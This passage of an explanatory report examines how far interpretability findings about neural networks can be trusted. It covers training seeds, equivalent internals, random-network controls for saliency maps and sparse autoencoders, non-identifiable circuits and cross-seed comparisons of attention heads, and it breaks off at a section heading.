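# When to trust an emergent property of a neural network: repeated training runs, changed inputs and explanations from the training objective

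## What is an emergent property of a network, and why might it be unreliable?

An emergent property of a neural network is a regularity in its internal workings or behaviour that nobody designed and that the training objective does not specify. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. This task does not require a concept such as "French" to lie along one direction in the model's internal numbers, or one component to specialise in copying repeated phrases, but researchers find such regularities. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, depends on them, but they may not hold for inputs that nobody has checked.

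### Training, seeds and the parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training repeats a cycle many times. In each cycle, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula scores the output, and an algorithm called the optimiser shifts each weight slightly to improve the score. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a language model, it is usually the error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers choose the objective, the data, the optimiser and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, but they do not choose what the finished weights compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks learn their capabilities rather than having engineers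 write them in.

A training run involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A single number, the seed, fixes them all. Training with a different seed but everything else unchanged produces a network with different weights that usually performs about as well. Several tools for analysing networks also need training, so they have their own seeds.

Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. They change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a long list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Between the layers of attention heads are feedforward layers, which are made up of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted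 sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. If their average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat" direction. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is about cats or whether it is true.

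Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a small second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic (2023) used SAEs because single neurons seemed a poor unit of study. Many were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

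A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one task. Researchers test such a claim by changing a component's activity. Ablation removes the activity, and patching replaces it with the component's activity on another input. If the output changes, the component mattered, at least for the inputs tested.

### Regularities that interpretation relies on

Probes and methods that steer a model by adding a vector to its activations work only if the model represents concepts as directions in its activations, or nearly so. Circuit research relies on a second regularity, that an attention head has one function. The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Sharkey and colleagues caution that heads and neurons often have several functions.

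Image classifiers provide a third example. A classifier's input gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and researchers display it as a heatmap to show which pixels mattered. In networks trained to withstand small disturbances of the image, these heatmaps tend to trace the object much as a person would see it, although the training covered only classification (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*).

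People also commonly use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Some researchers think these abilities unlock at a certain scale, while others think the jumps come from scoring rules with sharp thresholds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a third explanation, that training runs with different seeds fall into a good cluster and a bad one, and the odds of landing in the good one change smoothly with scale. That debate is about when an ability appears, whereas in this report an emergent property is one that nobody asked for, even if it appears gradually and in a small model.

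### Equal outputs, different internals

Training scores a network on its outputs, not on the internals that interpretation examines. If many different internals would produce the same outputs, the objective doesn't favor the ones that are easy to interpret, and two networks that behave identically could call for different interpretations. The machine-learning researcher Suraj Srinivas calls this the multiplicity problem and applies it to both gradients and features in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*.

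Features are the first example. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) consider a network of two layers with no nonlinear function between them, so that the output is W₂W₁x for input x and weight matrices W₁ and W₂. If the hidden vector W₁x is multiplied by a rotation O and the next layer's weights by the inverse of O, the two cancel and the output stays the same. This is true of any invertible matrix, not only rotations.

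Suppose the hidden layer has two units, one responding only to cats and the other only to cars, and the next layer computes 2 × (cat unit) − 1 × (car unit). If we replace the two units with their sum (cat + car) and their difference (cat − car), the next layer needs weights of 0.5 on the sum and 1.5 on the difference to compute the same result.

| Picture | Original units | Output | Mixed units | Output |
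|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | (3, 0) | 6 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| A car | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Both | (3, 1) | 5 | (4, 2) | 5 |

The two networks give the same outputs on every possible picture, not just these three. Yet someone labelling units would say the first has separate units for cats and cars, while the second has polysemantic units. The objective scores both networks the same, so no measurement of behaviour could settle which description it favours.

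After the mixing, "cat" still has a direction in the second network, (1, 1), and "car" has (1, −1), so a probe trained on that network would work. But the link between a concept and a particular unit is gone. A probe carried over unchanged from the first network would also fail, because it would read the first unit as "cat" and give a weak positive reading for "cat" on every picture of a car. This argument therefore applies to some properties more than others. If some direction carries a concept, that remains true after any invertible linear change. The angles between directions stay the same under rotations, but not under every invertible linear change. Even a rotation can change the meaning of a single unit.

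The case of gradients concerns the last step of a classifier. There the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens when someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit. Each exponential picks up the same factor, e to the power g(x), and the factor cancels in the division:

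exp(fᵢ(x) + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) + g(x)) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss don't change. But the gradient of each logit shifts by the gradient of g, and g can be any function.

For example, a classifier might take an image of two pixels, both with the value 1, and compute a "cat" logit that is twice the first pixel and a "dog" logit that is always 0. The logits are then 2 and 0, which gives a probability of about 0.88 for "cat". The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only the first pixel matters. Adding ten times the second pixel to both logits changes them to 12 and 10, but the probability of "cat" is still about 0.88. The gradient of the cat logit is now (2, 10), so a heatmap drawn from it would mark the second pixel as five times as important as the first, even though the second pixel still has no influence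 on the classification.

The same manipulation works on real networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies it to VGG19, a well-known image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered model's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities did not change.

Taking gradients of the probabilities, or of the difference between two logits, removes this ambiguity because g cancels out of both. But it doesn't solve the wider problem. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that models with nearly equal loss values can have very different loss gradients, because matching values at a set of points doesn't determine the slopes between and around them. A reader commenting on Srinivas's essay argued that gradients partly measure how a model responds to images unlike any real photograph, where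 changes go unnoticed because nobody checks.

### What holds the internals in place

The argument so far shows only that a network could have other internals. Training might still produce the legible ones every time, and there are two standard reasons to think that it always or nearly always does.

The first is that real networks are not linear. If we put a ReLU between the two layers of the cat-and-car network, the trick fails. For the picture of a car, the mixed units were (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0), and the output becomes 0.5, where the original network still gives −1. Researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis when a function acts on each unit separately, because this makes the individual units special. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cautiously concludes from this that neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful.

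*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes that always leave a network's function intact: reordering the neurons of a layer, and multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither does much harm to interpretation, since the cat neuron may change position or fire twice as strongly but still responds to cats. However, there may be other symmetries. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that mathematicians have ruled them out only under certain conditions, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is fixed apart from the two harmless changes, but the network as a whole is not.

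Brown and colleagues tested this on a trained image classifier with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer at random, froze it and retrained all the later layers, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as far as if the rotated layers had never been trained. So the choice of units matters to a nonlinear network. But when they compared networks trained from different seeds, the neurons did not match up, even in very wide networks and after the best possible reordering. A privileged basis therefore limits which sets of units a network can use, but still leaves more than one possible set.

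There is less reason to treat the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream as meaningful, because nothing acts on them one at a time except, in some designs, the normalisation step that keeps the activations to a standard size. *ARO* (2026) explains that with RMSNorm, the simpler form of that step, rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in a matching way leaves the model's function exactly the same. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a random rotation of this kind to a language model with 200 million parameters, and its loss of about 3.02 hardly changed.

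In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, although one would expect none to stand out. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. A later experiment, reported in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation: in a small language model, the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. The outliers therefore come from neither the training objective nor the architecture. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes, which removed nearly all the outliers, and it performed just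 as well.

There is some evidence that such rotations occur in ordinary training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of transformers up to the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m, proposes that networks of one architecture trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If that is right, the change shown in the cat-and-car table happens whenever the seed changes.

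The second standard reply is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts along directions. If it is true, mixing the units matters little, because a probe can still find each concept's direction. But the hypothesis is an empirical claim, and a network can produce the same outputs without satisfying it. For example, suppose we add the square of the original cat unit to the original car unit. A cat picture changes from (3, 0) to (3, 9), and no linear probe can read off "car" exactly, though a later layer could recover it by subtracting the square. That subtraction takes extra computation, which may be why networks avoid such arrangements, but they are still possible.

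### How much comfort to take from this

Srinivas acknowledges both replies but calls them "ad-hoc justifications". He grants that they are important observations, but argues that interpreting a model through "accidental structure" invites failure. He proposes building the structure in during training, through smoothness constraints or suitable architectural choices, and leaves open which would work.

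Recent findings about neurons can be used to support his view or to oppose it. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported on the neurons of a large open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that the neuron fires on from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Both results support the first reply, because they show that the units the architecture makes special are meaningful, more so than most of the field believed in 2023.

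Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100% of them became so after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the size of the model or its training data. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn. Interpretability was a side effect, and a later improvement could remove it in the same way. A good description of what a neuron usually does also doesn't establish what it does in other cases. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, accepts that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does but doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture.

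The properties Srinivas calls "accidental" differ in how well they can be explained. The special status of neurons behind a ReLU is not entirely accidental, because it can be traced step by step from the function, as the failed trick with the car picture shows. The outliers in the residual stream are much closer to accidental. The linear representation hypothesis falls between the two, since many observations support it but its explanation is less settled. The multiplicity problem therefore justifies asking for evidence about each property rather than dismissing them all.

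### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that copies repeated names and wants to rely on it, perhaps to monitor a model in use. The researcher first has to establish that the finding reflects the network and not the method used to find it, because more than one circuit can pass the same tests on the same network. Repeated training runs, changed inputs and explanations from the training objective can then help show whether the property will hold.

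If retraining the network with new seeds keeps producing comparable heads, the first result wasn't an accident of the starting weights or data order. This is called seed consistency, but it doesn't explain why the property recurs. The outliers in the residual stream, for example, would probably recur with any number of seeds, as long as every run used Adam.

Changing the inputs helps researchers avoid a different error, mistaking a fact about the test examples for a fact about the network. An attention head that copies names in short English sentences may do something else in computer code or in a long conversation. Shift stability is the degree to which a property survives a specified change in the inputs, and researchers can measure it only for the changes they test.

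An explanation from the objective describes the steps by which the objective, data, architecture and optimiser produce the property. It is meant to rule out coincidence, in which the property has held in every case examined but there is no reason to expect it in others. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one lets us predict when a property should fail. For example, the ReLU argument implies that individual neurons lose their special status if the function that acts on each one separately is removed. Explanations this short and easy to check are rare, and it is much easier to find one that is merely plausible.

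## Is the property in the network or in the method that found it?

Some analysis methods produce orderly results on any network, even one that has learned nothing. These results also pass the other tests, because the method will produce them under every seed and after every change of inputs. Researchers therefore need to rule out an artefact of the method first.

An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, is an extreme case. It uses no neural network, but its outline of a bird looks much like the heatmaps researchers use to explain why a classifier recognised the bird. If someone mistook it for an explanation method, its heatmaps would be perfectly consistent across the network's training seeds but contain no information about the network.

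The usual safeguard is to run the same method on a control network that cannot have learned the property, most simply one with random weights, and compare the results.

### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such controls for heatmaps. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images, so a heatmap that explains recognition should look different for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

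Plain gradients and GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values when passing back through each ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

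Other methods gave mixed results. Several of them in effect multiply each pixel by its gradient. After randomisation, the signs of their heatmaps no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the bird. The pixel values are one of the two factors, so the picture's outline survives even if the gradient is pure noise.

A network's architecture can also produce outlines in a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform patch all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it, so the heatmap shows edges even though the filter is random.

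*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different result for a random network, so it passed. Passing also doesn't show that a heatmap is correct. Plain gradients pass, but the gradient of a logit can mark a pixel that has no influence on the classification, as the two-pixel example in the previous section showed.

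### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
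- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input);
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token occurred, so that no word had a stable identity.

A language model scored the features in two steps. It first wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

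For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer transformer and Karvonen and colleagues' work on models of chess games both found a clear difference between trained and random networks. The failure is therefore not universal, but it occurs at the sizes where people most want to use SAEs.

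Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one token or a few. A feature that fires only on the word "bank" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score even when no learned computation produces it.

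In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the complementary control, keeping the trained language model (mainly Gemma-2-2B) but preventing part of the SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They fixed one or the other at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behaviour.

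The version with limited movement is a weaker control than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. Random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so a turn of that size leaves a lot of room for learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when it misses most of the features they were built from.

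According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), SAEs with a frozen decoder do much worse than trained ones on a more demanding test, in which researchers use a few features to control how a model works out who receives something in a sentence. Some methods also pass the random-network control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual coordinates of trained models, then repeated the search on random versions of them. None of 175 candidates reached the threshold in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 did in Mistral. The study used only one random network per architecture, but the contrast with the SAE results is large.

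### Testing against many random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave random values to all the weights of BERT, an early transformer language model. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

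Their remedy is to use random networks, instead of pure guessing, as the baseline. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the trained network must beat all 20.

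Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since a test with 20 copies is coarse and the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. The third task used Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names, with random copies that kept the trained embeddings. The final layers beat these copies by about 25 standard deviations.

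### A random network still carries information

A good objection to all these controls is that a random network still receives real text or images and preserves much of their structure. BERT with random weights still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors from each other whenever they occur. Averaging the vectors over a sentence keeps a rough record of its words, and a probe can learn which words go with good reviews. The probe's result is therefore true of the activations, whereas the salmon's brain response was a statistical accident.

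Heap and colleagues make the argument precise for SAEs. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few sources out of many, written x = Dz, where z lists how active each source is (mostly zeros) and the columns of D are the sources' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes only the sources' directions, so an SAE could find real structure in the output of a random layer. In experiments with small random networks that included nonlinear functions, the output sometimes looked even sparser than the input. They leave open whether the preserved structure or this apparent increase in sparsity explains their main result. They also say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, even though the average scores don't show it.

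How much a failed control matters therefore depends on the claim. The probe can still be used to sort reviews by sentiment, wherever the information comes from, but someone who claims that training led BERT to represent sentiment needs the trained network to do better than the random ones. Claims about emergent properties are of this second kind. A regularity that is present before training comes from the data and the architecture, so the training objective can't explain it.

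### One small network, thousands of explanations

Random controls can't detect non-identifiability, a different problem in which several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. A method with this problem finds something real but could equally well have found something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the common cause of most of these failures.

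The clearest demonstration comes from networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND). Another is to check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true.

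| A | B | OR | NAND | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate values, so researchers should be able to tell which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues tried the field's two main strategies for doing this.

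The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Running every possible subset of the network on its own revealed 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Interpreting each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations gave about 536 valid readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network using interchange interventions. For example, the OR-and-NAND algorithm gives the answer 0 on the input (1, 1). If its NAND value is replaced with the one from the input (0, 0), both intermediate values are 1 and the answer becomes 1. If certain neurons in the network hold the NAND value, copying their activations from the (0, 0) run into the (1, 1) run should also change the network's answer to 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network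 and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only the two algorithms in the table and found 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect is stronger. The largest network in the study, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

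Researchers can compare two circuits in a language model only on a sample of inputs. The circuits may diverge on other inputs, and researchers have no evidence for preferring either. This is a problem for the view, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it supports correct predictions and interventions. Physicists do work with different formulations of mechanics, but those formulations yield the same predictions in every case.

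### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions need a map that specifies which part of the activations holds each step of the algorithm. In the simplest case the map picks out neurons, but more often it is linear and picks out directions. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require either restriction, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without them.

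Under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can provably align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. Two of the assumptions are especially important. One is that different inputs always produce different activations, so no information is lost and the map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate values from the activations. The other is that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it. After a swap, running the map backwards can therefore give an activation that makes the network produce the required output. In that case the map computes the algorithm, using the network's activations only as input.

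Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". With a nonlinear map, randomly initialised Pythia models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, though they could not do the task. With linear maps, accuracy was high only late in training and roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

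This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify the preference formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network. Restricting the method to linear maps also makes it depend on the linear representation hypothesis, one of the emergent properties in question, so it can't provide independent evidence for that hypothesis. Testing the learned maps on new names was a more useful safeguard. In a further experiment, they failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data, whereas a map that had captured how the network handles names in general should have worked.

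### How much does a circuit vary when the network stays the same?

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can measure how much the result changes when they change the analysis slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The networks' weights stayed fixed, so all the variation came from the inputs and the analysis.

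Circuit discovery starts by giving each connection between components, or edge, an importance score. The score is the output of a patched run minus the output of a clean run:

S = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)).

Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered version of it, Mₑ is the activity on edge e, and Y measures the output. In the example with Anna and Tom, Y could be the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". If Y is 3.0 in the clean run and falls to 1.8 when one edge's activity is replaced with its activity on a sentence with other names, the score is −1.2, which means the edge contributed to the right answer.

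An edge's score differs from one input to the next. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of exact scores was about half the size of their mean (a coefficient of variation of about 0.5). Exact scores require separate runs for every edge, so researchers usually estimate them by multiplying a gradient by the change in activity. The standard deviation of these estimates was larger than the size of their mean.

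Averaging over many inputs reduces the problem. With 100 independent inputs, a coefficient of variation of 1 leaves an error of only about 10% in the mean. But the method then keeps edges above a cut-off and drops the rest, so small errors can produce different circuits. If the cut-off is 0.50, an edge that averages 0.51 in one sample may fall below it in the next, and an edge that averages 0.49 may rise above it.

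Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d, and another has b, c, d and e, they share three of five edges, so the index is 0.6. The measure is strict, because two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an index of only 8/12, or 0.67.

The study varied the inputs in three ways. For the bootstrap, it drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking examples at random and allowing repeats. It also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

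| Change to the inputs | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Oddly, the bootstrap disrupted the circuits most, even though it adds no new examples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges depend on the particular sample, while the general mechanism is more stable. However, the rows are not fully comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrased version.

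Changing the settings of the analysis had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two reasonable configurations gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for a task about comparing years. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, or three shared edges out of 35. The difference in size explains part of this low score, since two circuits of those sizes cannot score above 0.36. Their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20, so performance gave no reason to choose between them. For indirect object identification, another pair of circuits scored 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. Both circuits in that pair disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither explained the model well.

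This instability could arise because many circuits fit equally well, but small samples and rough approximations also make results unstable, so it doesn't prove non-identifiability. More data or better estimates could reduce the instability from those sources, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Stable results don't prove that a circuit is unique either, because a method with a fixed bias could return the same one of 85 valid circuits every time.

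Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The bootstrap average in their own study is well below that. If circuits from two networks trained with different seeds have a Jaccard index of 0.56, the seed may have made no difference, since repeated analyses of a single network agreed no better.

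## What does it mean for a property to return in a second training run?

Researchers can compare two circuits from one network with the Jaccard index because every edge has a fixed label, such as "layer 2, head 3 to layer 4, head 1". In a network trained from another seed, the same label may not refer to the corresponding heads. A layer's heads run in parallel and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping head 3 with head 7, weights included, doesn't change the computation. A new seed may put the same kind of head at either number, so two circuits could perform the same computation without sharing any labelled edges. Researchers who report that a property returned therefore have to say what they count as the same property.

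### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which parts of two networks can correspond. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers group cells by function, connections, timing or gene activity because individual nervous systems differ in detail. The examples below apply the axes to an attention head that attends to the previous token.

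| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every network has a head that passes on information about the previous token |
| Position | The head lies about halfway up the layers |
| Development | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation to other parts | A head in the next layer uses its output |
| Configuration | The head's weights lie in the same region of weight space |

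Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as additional evidence. Which axis matters depends on what someone wants to reuse. An engineer who wants to switch off the same head in a retrained network without searching for it needs the head to return in the same position. If the engineer has time to search, the head only needs to have the same function.

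Even "the same function" can mean several things. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four senses, in which networks give the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or have individual components with the same specialities. The two ways of computing XOR, for example, give the same outputs by different steps.

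### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested development and position on the Pythia models, whose developers have released nine additional training runs at each of several sizes, each with its own seed. The study covered all nine seeds at 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, 36 runs in total. It examined each run at 16 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), using sentences from ten English stories.

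For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, Trott calculated the average attention to the previous token:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

A(i, j) is the share of the head's attention from token i that goes to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. If a head's attention weights are 0.9 from "dog" to "The", 0.8 from "barked" to "dog" and 0.7 from "loudly" to "barked", its score on "The dog barked loudly" is 0.8.

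In every run, the highest score of any head began to climb around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all 36 runs. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks.

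The heads' positions varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. When Trott used a different measure, dividing each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the findings about position changed but those about timing held.

The high correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because every trajectory starts low, rises once and levels off, and curves of that shape correlate strongly even if their details differ. Pythia also has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so a head that formed at step 600 would look the same as one that formed at step 950. The higher peaks of larger models may partly be a selection effect, since Trott tracked the highest score among a model's heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 16 times as many heads as the smallest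 one. Nine seeds are also too few to rule out an occasional exception.

More basically, as Trott acknowledges, the study measured where heads attend, not what they do. A head can attend strongly to a token and still have little effect. Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put all their attention on the first token, which can effectively switch them off. In one GPT-2 model, what the median head would copy from that token was about 19 times smaller than what it would copy from others. A high score for attention to the previous token therefore only makes a head a candidate, and it would take an ablation to show that the model uses it.

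Timing can also vary between runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how a small language model organises tokens as it trains. Four seeds produced the same large-scale structure, but one part of it, the "spacing fin", developed differently. A group of tokens broke away from the main body during training in two of the seeds but not in the other two.

### Heads that pick out the sense of a word

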